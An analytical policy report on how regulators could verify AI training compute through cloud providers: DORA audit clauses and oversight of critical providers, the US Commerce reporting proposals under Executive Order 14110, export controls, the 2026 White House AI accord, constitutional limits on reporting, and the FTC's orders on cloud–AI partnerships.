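DORA sets basic terms for every technology contract and stricter ones for services that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with its licence. Among the stricter terms is the audit clause in Article 30, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, which requires these contracts to give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations, and the provider may not use other contracts or its own policies to obstruct them.

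A bank is in a stronger bargaining position than most customers when it asks for audit rights, because the law forbids it to sign a contract without them and every other bank in the EU will make the same demand.

A bank could probably leave the clause out of a contract to rent chips for training an experimental chatbot, because losing the chips would not stop the bank's business. DORA also lets the bank and the provider agree on another form of assurance, such as an independent auditor's report, if an inspection would affect the rights of the provider's other clients. This can keep one customer's information away from another customer's auditors.

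Progress in adding the terms to contracts has been uneven. At a seminar summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a representative of a large cloud provider said it had begun offering DORA terms in 2024. Alliancy's *Un an après l’application effective de DORA* reports that French banks have to put about twenty clauses into their technology contracts but are in a weak negotiating position with the largest American companies, so they want the European Commission to write standard clauses. In Malta, the financial supervisor found that some firms had only partly adopted the key terms and that a few supplier relationships had no formal contract, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026).

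### The register of contracts

Financial firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts, including those that don't support a critical function, and supply it to their supervisors. In the EU's template, firms list the provider and its parent company, the type of service, and the contract's dates and annual cost. For critical functions, they also state when the provider was last audited and how hard it would be to replace. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* attributes much of the renegotiation to this duty, because firms found gaps in their contracts after they had to list their suppliers.

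The register is fairly good as a financial disclosure. A supervisor can use it to add up what European banks pay Amazon, which Amazon's published accounts do not show. But the template has no field for accelerators or hours. If a bank spent €20 million on training a model, the register would show a cloud infrastructure contract for that amount and perhaps the business function it supported.

An AI developer appears in the register only if it sells something to a financial firm. The register then records what the firm pays the developer, but not what the developer pays for training compute. It may also list the developer's cloud provider as a subcontractor.

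### Direct oversight of critical providers

The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU agencies covering banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, oversee the providers on which the financial system depends most. They used the registers to assess how widely firms relied on each provider, for what functions, and how easily firms could replace it. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 providers as critical (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

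ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It also includes IBM, SAP and the data centre operators Equinix and InterXion, but not CoreWeave. The criteria for designation measure how much financial firms depend on a provider, so a cloud company could train the largest models in the world without qualifying.

Each designated provider has a "Lead Overseer" (one of the three agencies) and a dedicated examination team that includes staff from national supervisors, according to EIOPA, the insurance agency. The overseer can demand contracts and internal audit reports, question staff and enter business premises. If a provider refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion,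 the maximum fine is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months.

An examination ends in recommendations, and the provider can decline to follow them if it explains why. National supervisors may then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service, so even the strongest sanction in DORA works through the provider's customers.

The oversight has been fully operational since January 2026, according to the European Central Bank, which contributes staff to it. Alliancy reports that all 19 providers were under audit by late 2026. Its most detailed account comes from Orange, the French telecoms company, whose audit had lasted a year, with no result expected before February 2027. Séverine Zerbib, legal director of the division that serves business customers, said that the auditors had needed time to understand how Orange worked, and that about thirty points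 of concern had fallen to nine. The auditors also insisted on examining the whole company, not only that division.

The cloud provider at the Eurofi seminar described its early dealings with the overseers as constructive and asked them to judge how resilient its services were without prescribing particular methods. Both accounts come from companies under supervision, which have reasons to be polite about their supervisors. As of July 2026 the agencies had taken no enforcement action against any designated provider (PwC Legal, 2026), so nobody yet knows how they would respond to a serious refusal.

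Oversight is also weaker outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, note that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Under DORA, overseers may inspect premises outside the EU, such as a training cluster in Texas, only if the provider consents and the local authority does not object. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* explains that an agreement between the EU agencies and British regulators repeats both conditions for sites in the UK.

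### How banks carry out the audits

If every bank used its audit right separately, a large cloud provider would have auditors in its data centres all year. The EU rules that fill in the details of DORA therefore give banks several ways to check a provider. According to Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, a bank may use its own internal auditors, appoint a firm or, where appropriate, join a pooled audit. It may also use certificates and audit reports from the provider, but it may not rely on these alone over time, and it must keep the right to carry out its own audit.

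In a pooled audit, several customers of the same provider agree on what to examine and send a joint team. The team reads the provider's policies, interviews its engineers and tests a sample of its controls. Each bank then decides what the findings mean for its own systems. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which European banks and insurers formed before DORA applied, has audited Amazon, Google and Microsoft this way.

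Pooling audits saves work for both the banks and the provider, and gives a small bank access to auditors it could not afford alone. But a pooled audit can cover only questions the banks have in common, such as whether the provider controls entry to its buildings. A joint team has little reason to study what any one bank runs on the provider's machines, and the banks are often competitors who would not want it to.

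### What a service-organisation control report covers

Much of the routine evidence comes from reports that the provider commissions about itself. In a post on Amazon's cloud security blog, Andrew Vennekotter, who heads its regulatory assurance in the region, directs financial customers to a portal where they can download third-party attestations. The standard American form is the service-organisation control report, or SOC report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls. The main kinds are:

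- **SOC 1** covers controls that affect the customers' own financial statements. If a bank calculates interest on a rented server, its auditor needs to know that outsiders cannot alter the program.
- **SOC 2** covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means that the system processes data completely and accurately.

Either can be a Type 1 report, which assesses the design of the controls on a particular date, or a Type 2 report, which also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A Type 2 report lists the tests and any failures the auditor found. Providers usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

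The provider's management decides which services and control objectives the report covers. It often has little reason to include billing and metering, because a customer's auditor can usually check a cloud bill against the contract. If a report does cover metering, the report's auditor might run a machine for a known time, trace the usage record to the invoice, and check who can edit the price table or the usage database.

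In the $20 million example, a regulator could use such a test as evidence that the provider's systems record hours correctly. The test would not confirm the developer's own total, because the auditor's opinion covers controls that serve all customers, and the auditor may never have looked at the developer's account. Most large training runs use reserved clusters, for which a billing test would only compare the invoice with the order form and perhaps with the record of outages.

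The report also leaves out the customer's side, including its code and job records. A provider may also exclude its own suppliers, such as the landlord of a leased data centre. A regulator that wanted to use SOC reports as evidence about training would therefore have to specify their contents itself, starting with metering, allocation logs and how long the provider keeps them.

### The Bank Service Company Act

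United States law gives bank supervisors a more direct power, which doesn't depend on an audit clause in the contract. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a federal banking agency may examine services that a supplier performs for a bank to the same extent as if the bank performed them itself on its own premises. The bank must also notify its supervisor of the arrangement within 30 days.

Congress intended the examination power for companies that sorted cheques and kept ledgers, but supervisors have also used it on cloud computing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Their authority has a limit similar to DORA's. It covers the work done for the bank, but not an AI developer that rents machines in the same data centre.

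### How far the precedent reaches

The largest cloud companies have accepted audit clauses, hosted joint audit teams from dozens of customers and prepared for direct supervision, so the industry can no longer argue convincingly that outside inspection is incompatible with running a secure cloud. A law on AI compute could take the same legal form, requiring developers to sign only with providers that agree to open the relevant records.

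A bank wants to know whether its cloud provider is reliable, so it has some reason to choose good auditors and ask hard questions. If similar rules applied to AI training, the customer would be the developer, and the regulator would be checking the developer's own computing. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would not commission a thorough audit of the evidence, so the audit right would have to belong to the regulator, as it partly does under Article 30. Pooled audits by customers would be of little use.

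The inspections would also have to cover different systems. Lead Overseers examine the systems that a provider uses to serve financial firms, and a separate AI cluster may not be among them. It is uncertain how far they can look beyond those systems. Orange's auditors examined the whole company, while British oversight of critical suppliers covers only specific services that are systemic to finance, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Even a broad audit would check whether the provider keeps its customers' data separate and confidential. A provider that cannot see what its customers compute would do well in such an audit, but it would be a poor source of evidence for use verification.

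Audits are also slow. The reservation in the example lasts six weeks, and Orange's first audit has taken more than eight times as long. Later audits should be quicker, and Zerbib hopes they will take three to five months, but an AI regulator would still usually arrive after the training run had finished.

DORA may soon apply directly to AI developers. None was on the list of designated providers in December 2026, but Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, CNA reports. A company can also apply for designation, for a fee of €50,000. Overseers would then have powers over a business that holds its own job records, but they would use them to protect banks. The agencies' July 2026 statement on frontier AI was about how financial firms should manage the risks and put no new duties on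 developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. An overseer might reasonably ask whether a large training run could take chips away from the service that banks rely on, and answering would require some record of how the developer divides its capacity. The overseer would have no obvious reason to ask how many FLOP the run used.

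## US federal proposals to make cloud providers report AI training

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers and cloud providers to report large AI training runs to it. This requirement was aimed at AI training itself, whereas DORA gives European supervisors access to cloud providers because banks depend on them. The department published two proposed rules in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either rule was final. His administration has since turned to export controls and a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

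### The plans of autumn 2023

In September 2023 Semafor reported that the White House was considering a rule that would require cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon to tell the Commerce Department when a customer bought more than a set amount of computing power. If a company in the Middle East began building a large language model on Amazon's machines, for example, American officials would in theory learn of it early.

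A month later, Egan and Heim (2023) detailed a similar scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, aiming to close a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and no law required American providers to verify their customers' identities.

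Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering. The checks would apply to customers whose total FLOP exceeded a threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Training GPT-4 cost about $50 million by one estimate, and only a handful of customers would reach the threshold.

The provider would check the registration and directors of each of these customers, and anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it. The customer would describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for. The provider would then watch for signs that the description was wrong, such as usage that looked like training from a customer who had said it would only run an existing model. It would report to the government only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, for instance because they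 appeared on a sanctions list, could not explain their funding, or asked for far more compute than the leading models needed.

Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would take business from American cloud companies and push China towards its own technology. They also pointed out that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported one.

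### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It created three reporting duties, with interim thresholds that applied until Commerce set its own:

- Developers would report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports would cover training plans, safety test results and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
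- Owners of large computing clusters would report each cluster's location and total capacity. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast connections to each other and could perform 10^20 operations per second.
- Cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In the interim this meant a run above 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

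The earlier $20 million purchase would have triggered none of these duties, because it provided about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster with a tenth of the required speed. At the same price and utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 79 million accelerator-hours and costs about $160 million. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a cluster at the threshold has 100,000 chips and could finish that run in about 33 days. But Nvidia's H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and the order did not specify which to count. If 8-bit operations counted, about 50,000 chips would have been enough to reach the threshold.

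The earlier plan reported by Semafor would have required cloud providers to report any customer who made a large purchase, while the order covered only foreign customers who were training a model. Providers record every purchase but have much less evidence of training.

### The two Commerce Department proposals

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed reporting rules for cloud providers in January 2024 and for AI developers and owners of computing clusters that September.

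| | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Quarterly reporting proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Defense Production Act |
| Who reports | US providers of cloud infrastructure, including for their foreign resellers | US developers and owners of clusters |
| Trigger | A foreign customer trains a large model that could aid malicious cyber activity | A run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, current or planned within six months |
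| Content | The customer's identity and payment details; the run's estimated operations, dates and security | The activity itself, then answers to questions on training plans, security, ownership of weights and safety tests |
| Timing | Within 15 days of the transaction, or of having reason to believe that it occurred | Every quarter, with 30 days to answer questions |
| Maximum penalty | Civil: about $368,000 (in 2024) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is more. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | $10,000 and one year in prison, for wilful violations |
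| Confidentiality | General laws on trade secrets and business information | A specific ban on disclosure in the Act, with an exception for national defence |

Commerce's proposal was vague about when cloud providers would have to report AI training. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that a model had to meet technical conditions and have capabilities that could assist malicious activity, including denial-of-service attacks and the generation of misinformation. A general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters could meet the technical conditions. Commerce did not explain how anyone would assess a model's capabilities before it existed, or whether the provider was supposed to do it.

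The same proposal contained a much wider duty to identify customers. It implemented an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign account holder, however little they spent, and certify their procedures to Commerce each year. They would also have had to ask all customers whether they were foreign.

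The quarterly proposal was narrower. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would exceed the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. A company that had reported once would have to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing further to report, which would make it harder to stop reporting unnoticed.

The two proposals would have given Commerce little ability to check American developers' reports. Suppose OpenAI trained a model on a large CoreWeave cluster. OpenAI would report the training run, and CoreWeave would report the cluster and its capacity, but nobody would routinely have to report how many accelerator-hours OpenAI had used. At 35% utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold can perform almost three runs of 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. Commerce could have used the cluster report to rule out a claim that exceeded the cluster's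 capacity, but not to tell whether OpenAI had left out a run. The cloud proposal would have made the provider report the run too, but only for foreign customers.

The penalties for developers and cloud providers were also badly matched. A developer that spent $160 million on a training run would hardly notice a $10,000 fine, although the threat of prison might worry its executives. A cloud provider that failed to report a foreign training run of the same value could in principle have faced a civil penalty of $320 million.

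### After the order was revoked

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it.

The revocation removed the instruction behind the quarterly proposal, which never became a final rule. The Defense Production Act still lets the government demand information from industry, so a later president could revive the idea without new legislation. The cloud proposal was not final either, but half of it rests on a separate order that Trump issued in 2021 and did not revoke. That order covers identifying foreign customers and does not mention AI training. If Commerce finished only that half, it would get better records of who rents American servers, but no one would have to report what those customers train.

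Some states have since passed their own laws on training compute. Federal policymakers turned to whether Chinese companies should have access to AI chips at all.

### Renting chips under export control law

BIS has held for almost twenty years that selling cloud computing is not an export, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026). A company may therefore need a licence to ship a chip to a Chinese customer but not to let that customer use it over the internet.

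There are partial exceptions. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can attach conditions on cloud use when it licenses a chip export. An American who provides services to train an AI model may also need a licence if they know that the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo. Applying this second control requires some knowledge of what the computing is for. BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding inconvenient information about their customers. It is unclear how that guidance applies to a cloud provider whose product is designed to stop it from seeing customers' work.

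The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority to regulate remote use of controlled chips through licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. In early December it was still pending in the Senate, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual military bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

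ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports an interim final rule of November 16, 2026, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), intended to align controls on remote access with those on physical exports. The Standard describes the department's action that week as a restriction on chip shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies rent computing power. The two accounts are compatible if BIS is limiting remote access mainly by restricting where the chips are shipped.

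Export controls produce records as a by-product. Wise expects cloud companies to need stricter customer verification and documentation of each transaction if the bill passes. Chip sellers may add their own conditions. ABP Live reports that Nvidia has indicated it won't supply customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A customer would find it hard to show that it met this limit without counting the capacity it rents to each client, though that count would not show how clients used the capacity.

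### The White House accord and its outside auditor

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

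The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says the auditor will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls cover what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.

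None of the four clauses mentions compute, cloud contracts or spending, so the auditor has no stated right to see records of them. An auditor might still need some of these records, because the controls are supposed to operate during training, and testing whether they covered every training run would require a complete list of runs. The auditor would naturally check that list against the cluster's job logs. But according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord prescribes no single testing method. Whether the auditor looks at the logs will depend on what each company agrees with the firm it hires.

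The accord also has little bearing on cloud providers as such. Google has a large cloud business but signed as a developer of AI models, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave did not sign.

Officials met the companies again on December 3 to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, and to aim to hold the first meeting of the board committees by the end of January 2027. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date. The announced steps do not include having the auditor examine compute.

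Further federal measures could follow, as the accord acknowledges that its steps might one day become law. A federal task force created on October 4 is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That puts the deadline in early February 2027.

### Whether existing statutes are enough

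The Defense Production Act is mainly meant to ensure that industry can supply the armed forces. Critics of the quarterly proposal argued that Biden was using the Act to regulate consumer products, since testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers does not supply the military. They also noted that Congress had never voted for a permanent AI reporting system. Their case became stronger in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that courts should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

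One argument for the proposal is that the Act explicitly lets the president collect information for studies of the industrial base, and BIS has long used that power to survey private companies. The armed forces also buy AI from the same developers that serve the public, so officials have a reason to ask how much capacity those developers have and whether their models are reliable. I think the Act better supports the demand for the location and capacity of clusters, which looks like a normal industrial survey, than the demand for safety test results, which is further from the Act's purpose.

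The emergency powers law behind the cloud proposal explicitly lets the president require full reports on the transactions it covers. But those powers depend on a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction, which explains why the proposal did not cover American customers. Requiring cloud providers to report all large training runs would almost certainly take a new act of Congress.

### Searches without a warrant

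The *Patel* decision on hotel registers concerned hotels' own right to object under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Lu instead examines the rights of cloud customers, whose data the provider holds.

Lu argues that Fourth Amendment protection for a cloud customer's information depends on the kind of information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people cannot expect privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give them to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Lu concludes by the same reasoning that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect a cloud customer's purchases and usage logs. This reasoning is weaker for training data and code, especially if the customer has encrypted them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer "confidential computing", which keeps data in isolated hardware during processing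 so that the provider's staff can't read it, and customers who pay for this have plainly tried to keep their work private.

Courts have not settled whether encryption creates a legal right to privacy. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that it does not, because encrypting a message is like writing it in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu replies that in more recent decisions on mobile phones, the Supreme Court has given weight to how much a technology reveals and how hard it is to avoid using it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court protected location records even though a phone company held them. That case supports Lu's argument about training data more than it would support a company trying to hide its bills, since the number of chips a company rents reveals little about anyone's private life.

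The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it matters whether a provider that inspects its customers is acting on the government's behalf. Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse, which online platforms must report if they find them but have no duty to search for. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent because it had chosen to scan its users' files. Lu applies the same reasoning to the cloud proposal, which required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them. A duty to inspect customers' models would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because providers do not do this now and would struggle to claim a business reason of their own.

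If a cloud provider's software flagged a suspicious training run and no employee had viewed the customer's data, officials might need a warrant to look at it, even after a lawful report. Two appeals courts have held that officials needed a warrant to open files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others have allowed officials to open such files without one.

For the $20 million purchase, a reporting law could probably require the customer's name, the payment, the 10 million hours and the layout of the cluster. This information shows what the customer bought. The strongest privacy claims cover the job records, which show what the customer did with the cluster. The law probably could not require those records without a warrant or the customer's consent.

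### Compelled speech

Lu also considers the First Amendment, which protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose commercial facts if they are uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A duty to report how much compute a customer used, and on which dates, should pass easily. A court might examine a duty to report whether a customer's model could be used for cyberattacks more strictly, because that is a judgement.

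Lu's most ambitious claim is that a law could not make providers write software to decrypt their customers' data. Apple made a similar claim in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone by other means and the court never fully resolved the issue. Some appeals courts have treated encryption code as speech. Lu argues that code implementing a provider's promise of privacy expresses a view as well as performing a function, so an order to break it would force the provider to contradict itself. Other scholars reply that purely functional code isn't speech. Neither of the Commerce Department's 2024 rules required decryption, so Lu is arguing against a law the department had not proposed.

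Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures of usage and transaction data, but accepts that giving regulators less information may make the system less useful.

### The comparison with banks

Supporters of reporting point out that banks have operated under a more intrusive system for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act requires them to identify their customers, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The Supreme Court upheld the Act's main record-keeping and reporting rules in 1974, and ruled in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in a bank's records of their accounts. If the government can require banks to report cash deposits above $10,000, it is hard to see why it could not require a report on a $160 million computing contract.

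This is a good answer to the claim that any reporting by cloud providers would be unconstitutional surveillance, but it does less to show that the reports would be informative. A cloud provider's report would be a lead, like a bank's report on a large cash deposit. The bank's report also doesn't state what the money is for, and investigators have to find that out from other evidence.

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large transactions from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, which suggests that the $10,000 maximum penalty in the quarterly proposal was too low. Some customers avoided the reporting threshold by splitting a large transaction into several small ones, a practice called "structuring" that Congress eventually made a crime.

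An AI developer could stay below a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations per provider by training a model for some weeks with one provider, then copying the half-trained model to another and finishing it there. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch such cases, but warn that antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. Alternatively, a regulator or auditor could add up each customer's compute across providers. A developer could also use shell companies, a problem that the Treasury tried to solve for banks by making companies declare their real owners. In March 2025 it exempted American companies from that duty, so a cloud provider would have to find out for itself who owns them.

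### Customers who are also rivals

Many cloud providers compete with their customers. Semafor gave the example of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. If a start-up rented Microsoft's machines to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Microsoft would have to report it to the government.

The cloud proposal required providers such as Microsoft to ask customers for information that their bills do not show: an estimate of the operations in a training run, its start and end dates, and a description of how the developer protects the model. A start-up would not want to give a rival its release schedule or the details of its security. This is a strong objection to sending the information through providers. Providers could instead report the identity, payments and capacity that they already record, while customers sent everything about the model directly to the Commerce Department. Officials could then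 compare the two reports, which they could not do if the provider merely passed on what the customer had told it.

Egan and Heim think a provider could learn a fair amount, without asking, about whether a customer is training AI or running inference, because the two tend to need different kinds of clusters, with different networks between the chips, and the customer specifies these in its order. They concede that both training and inference can be very demanding and that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify.

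### Burden and the choice of threshold

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They expect a scheme for AI compute to cost far less because it would affect few customers, and the providers are mostly large companies that can afford it. That is plausible for a rule that starts at 10^26 operations, but much less so for the duty to identify every foreign cloud customer. Commerce combined the two, which gave providers a reason to oppose a training report that would have cost them little on its own.

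A high threshold keeps costs down but misses some dangerous systems. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, told Semafor that the September 2023 plan was "very shortsighted" if its purpose was to prevent harm, because facial recognition and other harmful tools need far less compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so over time, models as capable as those once covered can fall below a fixed threshold. Egan and Heim accept both points. They would leave smaller systems to other safeguards and have the government regularly review the threshold with industry. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would require more companies to report, including some less able to afford it.

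## The Federal Trade Commission's orders on cloud and AI partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, used an existing law to order three cloud providers and two AI developers to hand over the terms of their partnerships. It obtained private cloud contracts this way while the Commerce Department was drafting reporting rules that it never finalized. FTC staff published a report a year later but redacted many of the commercial details.

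### The power to demand reports

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission require a company to file "annual or special" reports, or to answer written questions, about its business and its relations with other companies. The commission can do this even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law and the government is not a customer. The Supreme Court upheld an order under this section in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Court reasoned that an agency may demand information relevant to a subject within its authority if the demand is not too vague.

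According to the FTC, the 2024 orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all three commissioners then in office voted for them. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) gave each company 45 days to answer and required one of its officials to swear to the response. The FTC demanded every agreement and side letter behind the partnership, going back to 2017. It also demanded documents written for senior managers since January 2022 about exclusive deals, the use of cloud computing in AI, and the company's willingness to supply other customers, including any discussion of prices and shortages.

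Some instructions in the orders resemble an auditor's tests for missing records. A company that used search software to choose documents had to give FTC staff a random sample of the ones it had excluded. If a company could not answer a question because someone else held the information, it had to say who held it.

The FTC's demand for agreements would cover a master agreement and its order forms. But the agency did not specifically ask for invoices, allocation logs or records of training runs, so it could learn the terms of a purchase without learning how the developer used the machines.

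### Investments that return as cloud revenue

In the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the agency's technology staff describe a pattern they call "circular spending". A cloud provider invests in an AI developer, and the developer commits to spend a large part of the money on the provider's own services. The staff published these figures:

| Partnership | Provider's investment | Developer's cloud commitment |
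|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Every number in the table comes from press reports or company announcements, not from the documents the FTC ordered companies to produce, so the public learned almost nothing new about the size of the deals.

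FTC staff found compelled documents suggesting that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one provider had said publicly that the two were separate and that different teams had handled them. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that building machines for its partner carried little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money.

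A commitment in dollars is a poor measure of compute because developers could spend the money on training, inference or data storage, and because the hourly price is uncertain. According to press reports cited by the FTC, Anthropic agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. At $2 per accelerator-hour, that would rent about 46,000 accelerators continuously. Google publicly offered discounts of around 56% on some AI machines to customers who committed for three years. A similar discount on the $2 price would raise the number of accelerators to about 104,000.

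Some of the partners' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised discounts, but FTC staff withheld the rates. The staff had not studied what other large customers negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether the partners were getting special treatment.

Discounts may also encourage developers to reserve chips that sit idle. The FTC quotes an internal document in which one provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this was causing "hoarding behavior".

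### How credits and investments distort the price

A cloud credit lets a customer use a provider's services up to a stated value without paying cash. Providers give credits to attract start-ups, and sometimes exchange credits for shares. FTC staff listed the effects of credits among their unanswered questions.

The earlier purchase of 10 million accelerator-hours at a list price of $2 shows the problem. Suppose a regulator sees only the amount the developer spent and divides it by the list price to estimate the hours:

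| Arrangement | Recorded spending | Estimated hours | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $20 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 40% discount | $12 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Free credits for the whole amount | $0 | 0 | 10 million |
| Provider invests $30 million, which the developer spends at $3 an hour | $30 million | 15 million | 10 million |

With the same assumptions as before about chip speed and utilisation, the cluster can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in each case. The regulator's estimates would range from zero to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

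In the last arrangement, the provider pays $30 million for shares in the developer and gets the cash back as cloud revenue. It still has to pay for running the machines, but it keeps the shares. A high hourly price makes the provider's sales look better, and the provider's investment covers it. The developer would normally have to give up more shares for a larger investment, which gives it some reason to resist a high price. The provider could remove that reason by overpaying for the shares.

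An auditor should check whether a cloud provider has overpaid for a customer's shares. US accounting rules generally treat such an overpayment as a discount on what the customer buys, much as they treat the shares that CoreWeave gave OpenAI. But a private start-up's shares have no market price, so an auditor may have to accept a wide range of valuations.

Revenue sharing can move part of the price into later years. Press reports suggest that all three partnerships give the provider a share of the developer's revenue, and documents the FTC obtained confirmed this for more than one of them. A provider might therefore charge little for compute now and hope to earn more from the finished model. OpenAI's profit payments to Microsoft were reportedly capped at $92 billion, far more than Microsoft's investment.

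The FTC could correct for most of this because it had the full contracts and order forms, which readers of its report did not have. A regulator interested in training should ask for accelerator-hours directly and use dollar amounts as a cross-check.

### What an investor learns about its customer

A cloud provider usually can't inspect its customers' work, but these providers learned a good deal about their partners in other ways. One provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information, and one provider saw weekly revenue trends. The FTC also found that partnerships gave providers access to models and development methods. In at least one partnership, the companies exchanged employees, who could spend most of their time with the other company's teams.

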